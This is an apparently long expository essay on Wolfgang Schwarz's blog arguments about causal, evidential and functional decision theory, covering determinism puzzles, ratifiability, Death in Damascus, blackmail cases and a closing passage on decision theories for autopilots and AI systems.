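The philosopher Cian Dorr argues that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different. On this view, CDT recommends affirming S in *Laws* and lowering your hand in *Past*, as Ahmed thinks it should. Ahmed objects that such a theory no longer deserves to be called causal. This doesn't worry Schwarz much, because he thinks Newcomb's problem and the idea that we judge a choice by what would have happened otherwise can still be used to support CDT. He says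 he would certainly prefer Dorr's theory to EDT.

But Schwarz doesn't accept this. If you lower your hand in *Past*, DL doesn't become true because of what you did. The act has no good results and you don't enjoy it, so it's hard to see what is good about it. Dorr's theory also has trouble with some less exotic decisions. Dorr imagined a man, Frank, who has devoted his life to defending the true laws and is deciding whether to give $1,000 to charity. If the laws would have been different had he given the money, then giving it would mean that he had devoted his life to a mistake, so he shouldn't give it. Schwarz points out that Dorr faces the same problem if Frank has instead devoted his life to a very specific hypothesis about the past.

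*Two Puzzles About Truthfulness*, which Schwarz posted before his series on Ahmed's book, presents another version, which causes trouble for EDT. You have strong evidence for both the laws and the exact initial state of the universe, and must affirm or deny their conjunction. If the conjunction entails that you will deny it, affirming it would certainly be a mistake. If it entails that you will affirm it, denying it would certainly be correct. So it seems you should deny it, although you are confident that it's true. Schwarz noted in 2014 that this happens however one supposes the act, because no possible world contains the laws, the initial state and the act that they rule out.

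In 2014, Schwarz suggested letting the outcome of an act be something that couldn't happen. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren develop a similar proposal using impossible worlds in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). But it's unclear how much utility to assign to a contradictory outcome.

By 2021, Schwarz preferred to say that CDT gives no verdict in *Laws* or *Past*, because subjunctive supposition is undefined for the propositions involved. There would then be no fact of the matter about what you should do. He put this tentatively ("I'm tempted to say") and left the details for another time. One obvious problem is that he had just said you should surely affirm S. He would also need to explain why the supposition fails here but works for everyday choices, since in a deterministic world, choosing tea instead of coffee would equally require different laws or a different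 past.

He didn't provide one when he returned to the topic in January 2023, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated. He also accepts that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Gallow tests each claim with a separate causal model. No single model can contain your choice, the laws and the initial conditions as separate variables, so his theory doesn't imply that the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same.

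Schwarz raised eleven objections. One is that, on Gallow's theory, you should accept a bet that the laws hold and another that the initial conditions are as you think, but the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept a single bet that combines them. Gallow called this a nice argument but said he was still undecided. Schwarz replied that a full model would have to contain a changed past, a violated law or an impossibility, and that all three are "intuitively problematic". He didn't mention his own idea that the supposition is undefined, and his later blog posts on decision theory are about other topics.

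### Why would you have done it?

In his 2019 post, Schwarz mainly discusses a different problem, which he hadn't seen anyone discuss. Suppose you have every reason to choose B, and you do. If you had chosen A instead, would you have had different beliefs and desires, or would you have acted against your reasons because of a glitch in your brain?

Suppose first that your desires would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. You are afraid of heights, so you stay away from a cliff edge. If you had gone there, you presumably wouldn't have been afraid. You may well think it better to stand at the edge without fear than to stay away because of it, so the theory wrongly implies that you should go. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If accepting had made sense to him, he would probably have had a stronger sense of duty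 and would have finished, so the theory wrongly implies that he should accept. This approach would also make it impossible to choose irrationally, because your desires would always fit whatever you did.

Now suppose your desires would have been the same, so that you find yourself walking towards the cliff for no good reason. You would presumably turn round at once, puzzled and disturbed, and see a doctor. But that reaction is irrelevant when we ask how good it would be to go to the edge. Schwarz adds that giving each possibility some probability would only combine the problems.

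Gallow replied in the comments in August 2019, signing as "Dmitri". He compared the problem to a puzzle he had learned from Ned Hall. Bob doesn't pay much attention to clothes, so he wouldn't have noticed if Gallow had worn a pink shirt today. But he would have noticed if a small miracle had turned the shirt pink in front of him. When we consider what would have happened, we take it for granted that shirts don't change colour, so we imagine that Gallow put on a pink one in the morning. In the same way, we could take for granted that your beliefs and desires don't suddenly change when you choose. We could also assume that you choose for some reason, not necessarily the strongest, and that it keeps motivating you until you have finished. You would then walk all the way to the cliff edge, frightened and irrational but not confused. We could likewise take for granted that Procrastinate never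 sticks to his plans.

In the last reply of the exchange, Schwarz found much of this plausible but warned that what we take for granted in conversation isn't always legitimate in decision theory. In the shirt example we change what happened that morning, whereas a choice can't change what happened before it. He also considered the case where you have no reason at all to go to the cliff. Gallow stipulates that you don't turn round, but Schwarz asked what you would say if someone asked you why you were going. If you noticed your bizarre mistake, it should trouble you, and if you didn't, you would seem to be deluded about your own desires.

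In *A dutch book against CDT?* (2021), Schwarz came closer to holding the agent's state of mind fixed. He would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, knowing that the opaque one is empty. He thinks it isn't obvious whether he would have believed that it contained $1 million if he had taken only that box, but that one can defend saying he wouldn't. In his example of where this matters, he enjoys finding out that he was wrong about something, and this is worth $2000 to him. If taking one box would involve expecting $1 million, the surprise of finding nothing would be worth more to him than the $1000 he gets by taking both, so according to CDT, he should take one box.

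### Choices that change during deliberation

Even when it's clear what would happen, CDT's advice can depend on what you expect to do. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an example with three boxes, of which you can take one. A demon has predicted your choice and filled them accordingly:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
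| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you start with equal credence in the three predictions, the red box has an expected value of (120 + 90 + 100)/3 = £103.33, and the other two have an expected value of £100 each. So you become inclined to take red. But that should make you more confident that the demon predicted red, which makes green look better. If you then lean heavily towards green, red looks better than green again.

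The textbook leaves finding where this ends as an exercise. Let p be your credence that she predicted red, and 1 − p your credence that she predicted green. Red is then worth 120p + 90(1 − p) = 90 + 30p, and green is worth 130p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 60p. Both are worth £110 when p = 2/3. Green looks better if p is higher, and red looks better if p is lower. So you end up undecided, with credence 2/3 that you will take red and 1/3 that you will take green.

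In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz assumes that you may choose an act only if it is *ratifiable*, meaning it still maximises expected utility once you are confident of choosing it. If no act is ratifiable, you should remain in a stable state of indecision, in which no act looks better than staying undecided. Taking the transparent box is ratifiable, since all three boxes contain £100 if she predicted that you would take it, but it is worth £10 less than being undecided between red and green. When there are several such equilibria, Schwarz prefers to require the best one, as he did for the pilots.

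Ahmed and others present ratifiability as a departure from orthodox CDT. Schwarz thinks it follows from applying CDT at the time of choice, when your credences reflect what you are about to do. In *CDT for reflective agents* (2021), he uses this idea to answer an objection by Andy Egan. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like that outcome unless you are a psychopath yourself. You are confident that you aren't, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT seems to recommend pressing. But once you decide to press, you should think that you are probably a psychopath, and pressing no longer looks good. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if you aren't a psychopath and −90 if you are, and doing nothing is worth 0. Schwarz thinks you should be 10% inclined to press. You then have credence 0.1 that you are a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.9·10 + 0.1·(−90) =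 0, the same as doing nothing.

Schwarz thinks of indecision as a distinct psychological state, from which a random process below the level of reasoning produces an act. In *Back to ratificationism?* (2014), he was tempted to treat states of indecision as further options. By October 2021 he agreed with Gallow that they aren't options, though he still thought they could be the solution to a decision problem.

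### Death in Damascus

In a case from Gibbard and Harper, you can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death has predicted where you will be and is waiting there. Whichever city you decide on, you should expect to find Death there, so the other city looks better and neither act is ratifiable. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, each city is worth 5 when you are evenly undecided, so it seems that you should stay undecided.

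In "Dicing with Death", Ahmed adds the option of paying a small fee to choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Tossing it would halve your risk of dying. But if you are evenly undecided, each city already seems to offer a 50% chance of survival without the fee, so CDT apparently tells you not to pay.

Schwarz replied in *Dicing with death* (2017) that it depends on what Death can foresee. Let d be the fee. The average results are:

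| Death can foresee | Undecided between the cities | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only if Death can foresee how your indecision will end but not how the coin will land. In that case, no act or state of indecision is stable under CDT. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision, because if you are undecided you can be sure you will die, and going straight to either city looks better. CDT doesn't recommend tossing the coin either. If you are certain that you will toss it, Death is no more likely to be in Aleppo than in the other city, so you might as well go straight to Aleppo and save the fee.

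Schwarz called this "a little awkward" but thought it had some intuitive appeal. Suppose the fee is that you lose your arms. EDT still tells you to toss the coin. But if you are confident you will toss it, going straight to Aleppo offers a fair chance of survival with your arms intact. Schwarz granted, however, that some unstable states are better than others, and that the coin toss is best by this measure. This gives Ahmed much of what he wanted, since anyone who uses the measure as a backup rule will toss the coin.

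In 2021, Schwarz admitted that even the original case, without the coin, has no stable solution if Death can foresee how indecision ends. The same ability would undermine the solution to the three-box case. Someone undecided between red and green would get an average of 120·(2/3) + 70·(1/3) = £103.33, less than the £110 that either box seems to offer her.

Schwarz wasn't sure what to say about such cases. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or decision theory gives no answer, or it's indeterminate what is permitted, or there is some backup rule. He disliked the second option because he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent. Suppose Death always foresees how indecision ends but is right about firm decisions only 60% of the time. Schwarz was tempted to say that you should just pick a city, which gives you a 40% chance of survival, even though you will then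 think that the other city would have given you 60%.

If it's all right to choose an unratifiable act here, it may also be all right when a ratifiable act is available. In his last example, the god Dionysos has probably predicted where you will go, even if you are undecided. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be there to involve you in a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will gas everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. If you go to Homs, another god will torture you whatever Dionysos predicted.

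| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs is the only ratifiable act, because if you decide to go there, you should expect the gas elsewhere, and −20 is better than −25. Yet it seems crazy to choose torture when you could expect to lose at most 1 by going to either of the other cities. Schwarz noted that you could defend going to Homs the way he defends taking both boxes, by saying that Dionysos foresaw your rationality and gave you bad options. Alternatively, one might first compare groups of options, settle on "Aleppo or Damascus", and then allow either. He left the question open. His preference for the best equilibrium doesn't help, because he thinks Homs is probably the only equilibrium.

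## Why he rejects functional decision theory

Death in Damascus is easy for functional decision theory (FDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that surviving is worth $1,000,000, that going to Aleppo costs $1000, and that Death predicts everyone perfectly. Death will be wherever you go, so you might as well stay in Damascus and save the $1000. A follower of FDT has no indecision to resolve, because she never imagines going to one city while Death waits in the other, as causal decision theory (CDT) requires.

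Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already gone through one round of revisions. In his 2018 post, he published the main points of his report and separately explained why he thinks the theory is wrong. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

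### How the theory works

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but both will display 7336, and if the sum were something else, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence" on a mathematical function. They also regard a decision as the output of a function, which takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. An accurate predictor has in effect already computed your function. So when you consider taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, you should suppose that the function returns "both boxes" in the predictor's model of you as well. The expected utilities are then the same as under evidential decision theory (EDT), and you should take one box.

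A gene that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't compute anyone's decision. If you suppose that your decision function returns "smoke", your chance of having the gene stays the same, so under FDT you should smoke. FDT therefore agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and with CDT about smoking.

Schwarz thinks the clearest way to state the theory is to change what one supposes. Let F(A) be the proposition that FDT outputs A in your decision problem. Then

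functional EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(O₁//F(A)) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Oₙ//F(A)).

CDT has the same formula with A in place of F(A). In Yudkowsky and Soares's own version, you should choose the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

V is utility, P is your credences, x is your observations, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets FDT's output to a, updates whatever depends on that output, and leaves everything else unchanged. The two versions largely agree, although Schwarz often writes about what FDT recommends in general, while the formula changes FDT's output only for one set of credences and observations.

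In this formula, your observations only determine which output you vary, and you don't hold them fixed. If both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, you evaluate taking both by supposing that FDT outputs "both boxes" for someone who sees a full box. You then conclude that the box would probably have been empty.

Schwarz wondered why we have to suppose something mathematically false here, when we could suppose that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, to suppose that you use a different decision function, because the predictor would still have predicted the output of your actual one. But if you had used a different function, a demon who scans brains would presumably have found it in yours. Their reply works better for twins, since your twin could still have had the same function even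 if you had a different one.

### Only what the choice can affect

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and she rarely approaches anyone who won't. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone.

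Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay the blackmailer. FDT advises refusing, because she probably wouldn't have approached you if you were the kind of person who refuses. He calls this advice "insane", since she has approached you and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He takes both transparent boxes for the same reason, since you can see what is in them and nothing you do will change it. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

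Yudkowsky and Soares try to weaken such intuitions with a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if she believes that you will pay her $1000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing, so selfish followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't pay, and she leaves them to die. Many people think you should pay. But the case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, where seeing the million corresponds to being in town, and many of the same people would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on how one tells the story.

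In October 2022, a reader named James objected in the comments that FDT does recommend paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. He is right. Suppose paying costs $1, exposure costs $100,000, and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability e, whether or not they would pay. A payer then receives a demand with probability 1 − e, so her average loss is 1 − e dollars. A refuser receives one with probability e, so her average loss is 100,000e dollars. Refusing is the better policy only if 100,000e < 1 − e, so e must be below about 1 in 100,000.

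Schwarz replied that such a blackmailer is still possible, and that FDT would then recommend refusing to pay $1. This is enough for a counterexample, though a more exotic one than the story suggests. But the counterexample also works with a larger demand. If the demand is $5000, refusing is the better policy whenever e is below about 4.8%, yet someone who has already received the demand would save $95,000 by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result. In their example, the demand is $1000, exposure costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers. Refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1000, so an FDT agent refuses even when she is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake.

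Another reader argued in 2019 that the cases where FDT does worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if she is merely good. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a somewhat better test is how a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them, and he expects selfish CDT agents to do better on that test. He added that he couldn't prove this test superior, and he later conceded that he had no neutral standard for when two people face the same choice.

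A third reader passed on an argument from the forum LessWrong that when you seem to be facing a blackmailer, you might be only a hypothetical version of yourself whose reaction she is considering. If you refuse, you are probably the hypothetical one, and the real you never hears from her. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood the argument but saw no reason in it to think that this matters to rational choice.

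### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If FDT outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. To evaluate taking both boxes, you therefore have to make a *counterpossible* supposition, one that couldn't be true. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas a follower of FDT who has worked out that it recommends one box must still ask what would happen if it didn't.

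Schwarz points out that mathematicians sometimes suppose what they know to be false, but only to refute it. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. None of those primes divides the result, so there must be another prime, which is a contradiction. In such proofs, they accept that whatever follows from the supposition would be true if the supposition were. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT recommended two boxes when it actually recommends one, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

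The graph in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula is meant to prevent this. It specifies what changes along with FDT's output, so you never derive everything that follows. But they don't know how to construct such a graph from evidence, or whether a satisfactory one is possible within Pearl's framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Another worry is that the resulting credences are incoherent. You presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic when you make the supposition. Some of these axioms entail that FDT outputs "one box", but under the supposition you are certain that it outputs "both boxes". You would then have credence 1 in some propositions and credence 0 in something they entail, which violates the rules of probability.

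This affects one of the standard arguments for maximising expected utility. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences (and, in some versions, beliefs) obey certain rules acts as if maximising expected utility. James Joyce proved one in 1999 that covers both EDT and CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it applies just as readily to FDT. They think FDT only changes how one imagines the results of an act, which Joyce left open.

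Schwarz doubts that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT. The theorem requires credences to remain coherent under supposition, and it requires you to be certain that you perform an act when you suppose it. But if you suppose that FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer, she probably never approaches you, so you never refuse her. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses *policies*, such as refusing if anyone blackmails you. You can have that policy without ever meeting a blackmailer, so this version might meet the second requirement, though credences would still be incoherent under supposition. Schwarz says it would be nice to see a representation theorem for FDT, and he doesn't argue that none could exist.

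He was also unsure how much else changes when you suppose that FDT gives a different output. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happens at a particular time, but FDT's output isn't an event of this kind. If you suppose that it outputs a certain act in one decision problem, you may not be able to hold fixed its output in another. In that case, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

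Schwarz admits that CDT has gaps of its own here, most obviously in cases involving determinism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two theories are in the same position, because a CDT agent imagines acting differently while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz asked, "Who says that?" He thinks that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we consider a scenario in which your decision function returns "one box". This seems right for ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem. CDT's difficulty is to say which of the possible worlds where you take one box are relevant. FDT has to suppose, for every choice, that the function returns something other than its actual output, and there is no possible world in which it does.

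A more recent essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, extends the objection to Newcomb's problem itself. The predictor's method is unlikely to be an exact copy of yours, and the essay argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether her function's output would also be different if yours returned something that it can't return. One could avoid the question by using ordinary conditional credences, but then smoking would count as a reason to expect cancer, which FDT was supposed to avoid. The essay also describes two predictors, one who simulates you and one who checks for a gene. Under FDT, you should take one box if the money depends on the simulation and both if it depends on the gene, even though the two predictors always make the same predictions.

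### Giving an agent better desires

Schwarz accepts that problems like Blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma have come up often in our evolutionary history. One might expect evolution to have favoured people who refuse to pay and who cooperate. But it could have done so by changing what people want. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prisoners are Twinky and her clone. Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. She then wants to minimise their total years in prison (her own come first in each sum):

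| | Clone confesses | Clone silent |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky confesses | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Twinky silent | 10 + 0 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If someone in a prisoner's dilemma cares enough about the other prisoner, silence is never worse than confessing and sometimes much better, so CDT also favours it. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Since utility in Schwarz's sense covers everything an agent cares about, pride and concern for others are as legitimate as a desire for money. If he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

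The same idea can explain why people react differently to Parfit's driver and the transparent boxes. Most people would be ashamed to cheat someone who had just saved their life, but few would feel that they owe anything to the demon in the transparent boxes case. If avoiding the shame of cheating the driver is worth more than $1000 to someone, CDT recommends paying.

James objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. He compared thought experiments to the tests programmers run on small pieces of code, which a decision theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score, however contrived the situation. He argued that if we may change the agent's desires whenever a theory does badly, we lose the standard for judging theories, and with it any hope of a provably correct artificial general intelligence. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing,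 and that by his own standards FDT fails every test in his post. He also noted that CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations, while FDT is still a sketch.

James is right that a selfish Twinky still goes to prison for five years. Schwarz doesn't deny this, and he even allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT in a world like ours. His proposal shows only that evolution, or an engineer, could get the benefits of cooperation without FDT.

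### Procreation

An engineer would be interested in the effects of an agent's own dispositions. But an agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if the theory itself gave different advice, which would also affect other people who follow it. Schwarz thinks this leads to even stranger results. In his example, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know they would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that you wouldn't exist, and you would much rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children.

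Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to you, a life with children 8, and not existing 0. Let r be the probability that you wouldn't exist if FDT's advice were to remain childless. That advice is then worth 10(1 − r), which is less than 8 if r is above 0.2. Under CDT, you should choose the childless life because your existence is already settled.

James argued that the situation is impossible. Your father's existence didn't depend on his choice, as yours supposedly does, so he would have had no reason to have children. If his existence depended on his own father's choice, the same question would arise about the grandfather, and a reader had pointed out in 2019 that this chain has to start with someone who had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he had only assumed you have reason to *believe* that your father faced the same choice. CDT and EDT handle this without paradox. He was willing to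 be corrected, but he wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case. That would require a graph showing how your father's decision depends on FDT's output for your credences and observations, and there is no agreed way to draw one.

Another reader objected in January 2022 that the comparison is unequal, because someone who follows CDT can have a good life, while someone who follows FDT has to choose between a bad life and none. Schwarz did not reply. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* discusses a similar objection by a blogger called Heighn, and replies that people who take CDT's advice remain childless and do better. By the standard Schwarz defended in 2021, which supporters of FDT would reject, the two face the same choice, since both already exist and either can remain childless.

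A case from the comments in May 2020 avoids questions about existence. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out what FDT would advise him to do on Friday, and that she would have paid him only $10 if it had advised keeping the money. According to FDT, Fred should return the $9, since $11 is better than $10. But Alice's payment depended on FDT's advice, not on Fred, so he would have received the $20 whichever theory he followed, and if he follows CDT, he keeps all of it.

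Schwarz later added a link to what he called an even more obvious case, presumably Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already discussed a mind reader who does this. They grant that FDT agents lose in that case, but claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. If someone punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent will always lose, even though the punishment is for an act.

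Schwarz doesn't see why Newcomb's Revenge is any less fair than Newcomb's problem, since both demons reward a disposition. The demons do differ, in that only the one in Newcomb's problem rewards what you are about to do. But this difference makes Newcomb's problem fair only if the contents of the box count as depending on your behaviour, which supporters of CDT deny. Alice's offer is harder to dismiss as unfair, because she treats everyone alike and how much Fred ends up with depends only on whether he returns the $9.

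### Artificial agents

In the discussion of three autopilots that led to the three pilots problem, the commenter "D" suspected that an autopilot following FDT would crash the plane. An autopilot has to choose commands that fit its instrument readings, but one that follows FDT might evaluate a command by supposing that all the autopilots had also issued it in the past, which would contradict those readings. Schwarz didn't see the problem at first, but he came to share the worry that FDT is likely to go wrong when an act must closely fit the actual past and present. He still wanted a simple example to confirm it.

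In the same reply, on 27 November 2022, he wrote that he wasn't sure whether arbitrary AI systems should follow CDT either, even setting aside that its calculations are intractable. If we know how a system will interact with others, it may be better to treat it as part of a larger agent and optimise that agent as a whole. The three autopilots would then be parts of one pilot. He thought paradoxes of voting suggested that building the larger agent by combining the preferences of autonomous parts would be a bad idea. But he thought there was still a problem about what an autonomous agent should do in such a badly designed system.
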